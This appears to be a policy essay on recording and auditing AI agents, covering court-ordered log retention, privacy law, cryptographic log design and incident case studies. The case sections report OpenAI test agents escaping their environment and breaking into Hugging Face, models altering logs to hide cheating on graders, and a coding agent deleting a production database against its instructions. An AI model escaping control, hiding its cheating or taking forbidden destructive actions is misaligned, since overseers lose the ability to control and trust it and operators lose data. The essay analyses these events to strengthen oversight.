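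OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains whom the order affected. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order suspended this for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not for Enterprise and Edu. It also covered data from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

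Many agents run on OpenAI's API. If the licence theft had happened that summer and the purchasing agent had used the API without a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep the supplier's email because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles.

In June 2025, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed between the parties, ended the duty to preserve new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep what it had set aside by then, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also continue to preserve new data from accounts linked to websites the publishers listed.

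The publishers suing OpenAI first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had drawn this sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. These chats were older than those under the preservation order.

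On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that at most 0.006% of the conversations could support the claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word. That would be at most 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, ruling that Judge Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Judge Wang relied on: using a sample instead of tens of billions of logs, removing identifying details, and restricting how the parties use the material through a protective order. The logs could be relevant even if they contained none of the publishers' articles,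 because OpenAI's defence depends on how people normally use ChatGPT.

Judge Stein also considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phones the police have tapped, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. This reasoning is less convincing for an agent's log, because the supplier who emails the purchasing agent's firm hasn't voluntarily given anything to the company that runs the model.

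On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to remove identifying details from the logs.

The publishers asked the court in July to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, and that request appears to be undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle the main copyright questions without a trial.

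### Duties to erase and duties to keep

European data protection law favours records that contain little personal data and are kept only briefly. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs (*minimisation*) and keep it in identifiable form only as long as it needs it (*storage limitation*). People can often demand that a company erase their data.

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't meet the second exception by itself, which probably explains why the October 2025 agreement left out European users' data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

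The purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so its firm can't rely on the AI Act's logging duty. The firm would have to show that its interest in the log outweighs the interests of the people in it. Preventing fraud is a good reason to keep payments, rule checks and recent emails for six months. Keeping every email for four years in case one turned out to matter would be much harder to justify.

China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies to keep personal data for the shortest time necessary. If another law sets a longer period, a company may only store and secure the data it would otherwise have to delete. This seems a sensible compromise, at least if the authorities don't treat the stored data as an archive for their own use.

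Unclear rules tend to make companies keep more records. In the podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discussed how American financial firms treat records of chatbots and agents. Regulators have told these firms that the existing rules apply, but have not settled which outputs count as records. Some organisations therefore keep everything from Microsoft's Copilot for longer, because they think this does no harm.

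The OpenAI case suggests otherwise, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand whatever a company has kept. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought OpenAI might have avoided the privacy problem by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. A company has to make that choice early, because once it can expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to preserve relevant evidence, and routine deletion becomes risky.

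### The EU rulings on general retention

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar conflict over phone and internet records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (April 2014). A 2006 directive required telecoms companies to keep data on every customer's communications for between six months and two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court struck the directive down because it covered everybody, including people with no link to crime, and put too few limits on access.

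Several governments kept similar national laws, and the Court gradually set out what they could require:

- *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (December 2016) ruled out general and indiscriminate retention, even for fighting serious crime.
- *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020) allowed general retention for a limited time if a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision. The ruling also allowed retention targeted at particular people or places.
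- *SpaceNet* (September 2022) rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. A short period didn't make up for covering nearly everyone.
- A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (April 2024) was more lenient. France could have internet companies keep IP addresses to identify people suspected of sharing copyrighted files, provided that the companies stored the addresses strictly apart from data that would reveal users' private lives.

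In October 2024 the Court ruled that police may access data already stored on a phone, even when investigating less serious offences, but that a court or independent authority must normally approve the search first. In the case, Austrian police had intercepted a parcel of cannabis addressed to a man and then tried to unlock his phone.

The retention rulings concern laws that make telecoms companies store data so that the authorities can use it. They don't directly cover the AI Act's logging duty, which is much narrower and serves product safety. They also don't stop a company from logging its agents for its own purposes, which is mainly a matter for the GDPR.

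The reasoning behind them applies more widely because it rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds all EU legislation. In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the Court applied the Charter to records that airlines collect for their own business and pass to the authorities. It accepted six months' retention for all passengers but rejected five years for those with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime.

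The Court acknowledged in 2014 that the 2006 directive didn't affect the essence of the right to privacy, because companies weren't storing what people said. A law that required every agent to log its prompts and emails for police use couldn't rely on that argument, so it would probably fail. A duty to record only the amount, time and approval of large payments would have a much better chance, particularly if companies kept the payer's identity separately.

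### Logs that fewer people can read

**Redaction at entry.** Software can remove sensitive details before it saves an entry, so that nobody can later steal or demand them. In the licence trace, an ordinary filter would replace the account numbers with "[ACCOUNT]", and the investigator couldn't tell whether the €4,800 payment went to the thief's account or the supplier's.

A better filter replaces each account number with a code that stays the same throughout the records. If the supplier's usual account is A-04 and the payment went to A-17, an investigator can see the mismatch without seeing either account number. The investigator would still need the bank's help to find out who owns A-17, and someone with enough context might guess whose account a code represents.

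The OpenAI case shows how badly redaction can go. OpenAI produced the 20 million-log sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. The judge put this at over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". According to the motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, a less redacted version in January still hid some of their names and web domains, which hampered their searches. OpenAI could redo the redaction because it still had the original logs, which a company that redacts at entry wouldn't have.

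A firm can encrypt each part of an entry with a different key. For example, engineers could read times, tools and errors, the fraud team could read amounts and accounts, and only a data protection officer could read the text of emails. This works well against curious colleagues, but it slows investigations, because ordinary search doesn't work on encrypted text and an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for may need every key. It also gives no protection if a court orders the firm to decrypt the records.

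**Decryption by several parties.** *Secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key so that no single holder can use it. To require any two of three holders, the firm treats the key as a number s, picks a random number a and a prime p, and gives holder number x the share

f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

"Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. If s = 7, a = 3 and p = 11, the firm gets f(1) = 10, its auditor gets f(2) = 2, and a staff representative gets f(3) = 5. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, s, but a single share is compatible with every possible key. Real keys are numbers with nearly 80 digits, so nobody can find one by guessing.

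Splitting the key delays access to the log. A bank may be able to recall a transfer within hours, but the auditor and the staff representative might take days to agree. If two holders lose their shares, nobody can read the log again. The method also protects against a government only if that government can't compel enough of the holders. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption, so splitting a key among three Chinese companies would give little protection there.

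**Destroying the key.** Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, which seems to make erasure impossible in a tamper-evident log. The solution is to encrypt each entry eᵢ with its own key kᵢ and calculate the hash from the encrypted version:

cᵢ = Enc(kᵢ, eᵢ)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

If the firm destroys the key kᵢ and every backup of it, nobody can feasibly read the entry, but the encrypted text and the hash remain, so the chain still passes its checks. France's data protection authority said in 2018 that a similar method for blockchains comes close to erasure, though it isn't strictly erasure.

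The software hashes the encrypted text. If it hashed the bare account number instead, anyone could find the number by hashing every possibility until one matched. With ten unknown digits there are 10 billion possibilities, which a good graphics card can try in seconds.

Once an entry's key has been destroyed, the investigator can still prove that the entry existed at a certain place in the log, but not what it contained. Even if the bank produces its own copy of the payment, nobody can check that copy against the unreadable entry. The firm should therefore log who ordered each key destroyed, when and why. Otherwise a manager who had suspended a payment rule could destroy the evidence and claim to have done so for data protection.

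### When privacy protects the operator

Powerful companies and governments also benefit from weak records. In November 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI accused it of using concern for its users as a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). In a July 2026 motion, they allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order, and had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted them. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching its logs, although it had already searched such data and had held 78 million de-identified conversations since 2023.

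OpenAI rejects this. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. But Judge Wang found in March that OpenAI's witness on these matters was poorly prepared and that the company's objections had obstructed the questioning of that witness.

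OpenAI's concern for privacy can be genuine and also help its case. Nearly all of the 20 million conversations came from people with no part in the dispute, and few of them would want newspaper lawyers to read their chats. But without logs, the publishers would have to take OpenAI's word for what ChatGPT does. If a government AI agent wrongly stopped someone's benefits, that person would be in the same position, with far less money for lawyers.

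Much of the conflict goes away if the operator splits the log in two. One part would cover the operator's conduct: the model version, the rules and who wrote them, the approvals, and any keys destroyed. It would contain little about users, so the operator could keep it for years and shouldn't be able to erase it alone. The other part would hold users' requests and documents under separate keys, with a short default retention period that a user could extend during a dispute.

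A drawback of the split is that the decisive evidence may be in the second part. In the licence theft, the first part would show that no rule had checked the account number, but the planted instruction was in the email. The supplier took two months to complain, so a firm that destroyed the keys to its emails after 30 days would never find out how the thief had done it.

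## What incidents and earlier mandates show

Most companies can still choose how much of an agent's log to keep and how much to tell outsiders, because the EU's logging duties haven't started and most guidance on agents is voluntary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the developers of 30 prominent agents had published by 31 December 2025.

The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming skills and that could make at least three tool calls by themselves. The final list had 12 chat assistants, 13 platforms on which businesses set up agents, and five agents that operate a browser or a device. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each one from public documents. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but fewer than a quarter replied and only four sent substantive comments.

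| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
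| A stable user-agent string and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| A user-agent string that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser's | 6 |
| A system card for the agent itself, and not only for its model | 4 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The business platforms had the highest share of blank safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. This is worrying because some agents on the business platforms start automatically when an email arrives or a record changes, with nobody watching.

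The index measures what companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents, and a company that publishes nothing may keep excellent logs. They also left out agents that companies use only internally. Still, the index is a useful baseline because its cut-off date came before China's Implementation Opinions and the start of the EU's logging duties. If later editions find the same gaps among agents that those rules cover, the rules probably haven't made companies much more transparent.

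### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for the answers to the exercise. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agent that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the index leaves out such agents.

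Hugging Face had a good record of what happened on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to analyse them and reconstructed the timeline in hours, which it said would usually take days.

The log's detail mattered as much as its length. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agent's actions failed, and that every destructive command it sent to cloud services was a "dry run", which simulates an action without carrying it out. A log of command names alone would have suggested attempted sabotage. OpenTelemetry's default settings could produce such a log because they leave out the parameters of tool calls.

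Hugging Face couldn't tell from its log who had sent the agents. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. An identifier carried by the agents would have made the link quicker to establish, but an agent can't be relied on to present one while it is breaking in.

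OpenAI's own monitoring had produced warnings well before that:

| Alert | What triggered it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual activity on the internal network | Staff traced it to the exercise and advised that there was no need to stop |
| 5 July | The failure of an internal service that the agents had been using heavily | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and made repairs; exercises resumed on 7 July |
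| 19 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the exercise and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first two alerts. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had correctly traced the June alert to its source and then let the exercise continue, so more logging would not have prevented the delay.

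The exercise should have been isolated from the internet by several independent controls, so that one flaw couldn't defeat all of them. OpenAI has since added such controls. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are now also expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June alert might well have ended the exercise.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software it uses for its coding product cut the rate at which the models compromised outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original. These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because the company ran the tests afterwards, on an incident it already understood.

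The investigation also produced good evidence for storing logs where an agent cannot change them. In training and evaluation runs, OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

Guardrails also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first sent the attack log to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company completed the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines. A rule that requires strict filters should therefore include a way for verified investigators to bypass them.

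Outsiders could examine OpenAI's side of the incident because the company gave them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. In October 2026, the research organisation METR reported that an outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps in coverage.

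The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 AI experts, made the incident the subject of its first brief, in September. According to the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel is more concerned that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that today's safeguards may not work on agents that can understand them and plan around them.

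*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the UN's AI panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a technical problem, and so neglects corporate liability.

OpenAI's records support both sides. The unheeded alerts are a failure of oversight, but OpenAI's review of one training run found that the model increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. To find the second problem, a regulator would need records of training as well as use.

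The EU's logging duty probably wouldn't have applied to either, because the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market. The most serious recorded case of agents escaping control therefore happened at a stage the best-known logging rule doesn't cover.

### The deleted database

The April incident was much simpler. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

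An AI agent that reportedly deleted a company's entire database had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

Crane could identify the request that did the damage, but why the agent made it is less certain. Part of the explanation comes from a written "confession" the agent produced afterwards. Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) rightly advises caution about this. Like a model's written reasoning, a confession doesn't prove what caused the action. The prompt and reasoning from just before the deletion would be better evidence.

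The restrictions that would have helped are fairly obvious from TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*:

- Railway's software deleted the data without asking for confirmation. A confirmation step outside the model would have given a person the chance to refuse.
- The agent found an access token with broad permissions. A token limited to the test environment couldn't have touched the live data.
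- The backups were on the same storage volume as the database. Separate backups wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but they would have made it much less serious.

A policy engine could also have blocked the request, provided every request to Railway passed through it. Logging would not have changed the outcome, because nobody can read an alert and respond within nine seconds. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

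### The stock market's audit trail

American regulators have already tried to require a complete record of fast, automated activity. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Gensler (2023), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that regulators had no consolidated data on orders because exchanges kept separate audit trails that varied in format and accuracy. Regulators didn't publish their full reconstruction until the end of September.

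Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed what became the **Consolidated Audit Trail**, a single database meant to track every order in US shares and options throughout its life. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and in 2016 approved the industry's plan for carrying it out. According to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, the database has been operational for trading activity since 2020, ten years after the crash.

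In June 2010, only about five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers that paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The circuit breakers didn't need a common data format or a record of who had placed each order. Governments that want to make agents safer quickly could probably also impose a few simple limits long before they have a complete system of records.

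Mandatory limits can fail too. By 2012, brokers had to check orders automatically before sending them to the market. That August, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital still sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

The audit trail has cost far more than regulators expected. Katten, a law firm, reports that the annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. The parties have also fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. An interim model now splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and the seller.

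Regulators use the audit trail's data. SEC staff drew on it to study the frenzied trading in GameStop shares in January 2021, and the agency has used it in writing major rules. SIFMA, which represents brokers and banks, objects to its use in rulemaking. It is much harder to show that the audit trail has prevented misconduct, because it covers the whole market and there is no similar market without one to compare with it.

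The original design of the consolidated audit trail would have put investors' names, addresses and social security numbers in one place, and critics feared hacking and government surveillance. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020. PolicyRisk's *SEC Files Fuzzy Amendment to Financial Audit Trail System* (2025) describes a later plan to delete customers' names and other personal details already in the system. By April 2026, according to SEC chair Paul Atkins, brokers had permanently stopped reporting such information, and reforms had cut projected costs by over $100 million a year (AllMind AI's *SEC Seeks Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail*). Some of the savings came from keeping data for a shorter time (XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026).

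The SEC is now reviewing the whole system. In April 2026 it asked for comments on the system's cost, security and effects on civil liberties (SEC, 2026), and Katten lists abolition among the options. Trade groups broadly supported an overhaul, and SIFMA wanted the SEC to run and pay for the database (PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*). PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* reports that the agency would take charge under a later SEC document, and MLex's *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* reports that the SEC also plans to rescind the 2012 rule.

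A central database of agents' actions would probably have worse problems. An agent's log may contain someone's medical results, while a share order has a few standard fields. The stock market also has a limited number of exchanges and registered brokers, and the SEC can punish all of them. It would be cheaper and less dangerous to have each company keep its own logs in a common format and require it to produce specific entries after an incident.

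### Where a mandate doesn't reach

Agents have no equivalent of the registered broker. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer, so the user can change its code, switch off its log or remove a rule that blocks payments. If the project's maintainers made logging compulsory, anyone could publish a copy without it.

The AI Act mostly doesn't regulate this kind of use. It exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or come under its bans or transparency rules, and it doesn't impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who has OpenClaw sort their email at home therefore doesn't have to log anything. A company that used it to rank job applicants would have to comply, but a regulator might never find out about it.

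The maintainers can still do a lot of good through the default settings. Most people never change these, so an agent that comes with logging on and asks before deleting anything will usually stay that way. This protects ordinary users from accidents, which may be the most a government can expect from software it can't control.

If OpenClaw sends its prompts to a commercial model, the model's provider can keep records and refuse service. Running an open-weight model on the user's own machine removes both safeguards. Hugging Face used such a model for a legitimate purpose, but an attacker could use one for an attack.

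The law may cover foreign services without being enforceable against them. The AI Act applies to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. A company with no staff, assets or reputation to lose there can ignore a fine, and criminals in any country will ignore the rules.

Victims' records are more useful against both. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own log without help from the attacker's side, and it would have had that log whoever sent the agents. Requiring banks, hosting companies and other likely targets to keep good records may therefore do more against malicious agents than imposing duties on the agents' operators.

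### Possible control points

Governments can also work through companies that agents depend on:

| Control point | What it could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | A stop button, an identifier and logging by default | Software that people download elsewhere |
| Device makers | An identity code, as China plans for devices with pre-installed agents | Ordinary computers, which can run almost any program |
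| Model providers | Records of model calls and refusal of service to abusers | Open-weight models on users' own machines |
| Payment services | Proof of the principal, payee and limit, or a delay for new payees | Leaks, deletions and other harm without a payment |
| Hosting companies | Confirmation or a waiting period before permanent deletion | Harm to systems that they don't host |

Payment services and hosting companies are the most promising places to apply safeguards, because they control what needs protecting. A bank that delays the first large payment to a new account will delay it whether the request comes from OpenClaw, a foreign service or a thief. App stores and device makers can set conditions only for agents that pass through them, which the most dangerous agents are the least likely to do.

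Every control point gives the company that runs it some power over its rivals, as China's rule that apps may refuse agents does for app companies. Rules about specific actions, such as deleting a database, give companies less of this power than a general right to approve agents does.

**Small firms.** The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Human oversight would cost the company using the system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates predate today's agents, but they suggest a firm may spend more on people than on records. At €40 an hour, the 336 hours of alarm checking in the earlier filter example would cost about €13,400, far more than storing the logs.

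Many of the other costs are the same whatever a firm's size. If designing a log and writing the rules for an agent costs €20,000, that is 2% of annual turnover for a firm with €1 million and 0.02% for one with €100 million. Exempting small firms would save them money but leave their customers exposed, since a small firm's agent can access as much data as a large one's. A better approach is to base the duties, such as the amount of logging, on what the agent can do.

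Regulators could also put more of the duty on the platforms that small firms use. Staufer and colleagues found that agent-building platforms generally offer guardrails as optional extras and leave customers to set them up. Logging everything its agent did would not have prevented PocketOS from losing its database, but a confirmation step at Railway would have protected all of Railway's customers, including those with no security staff.
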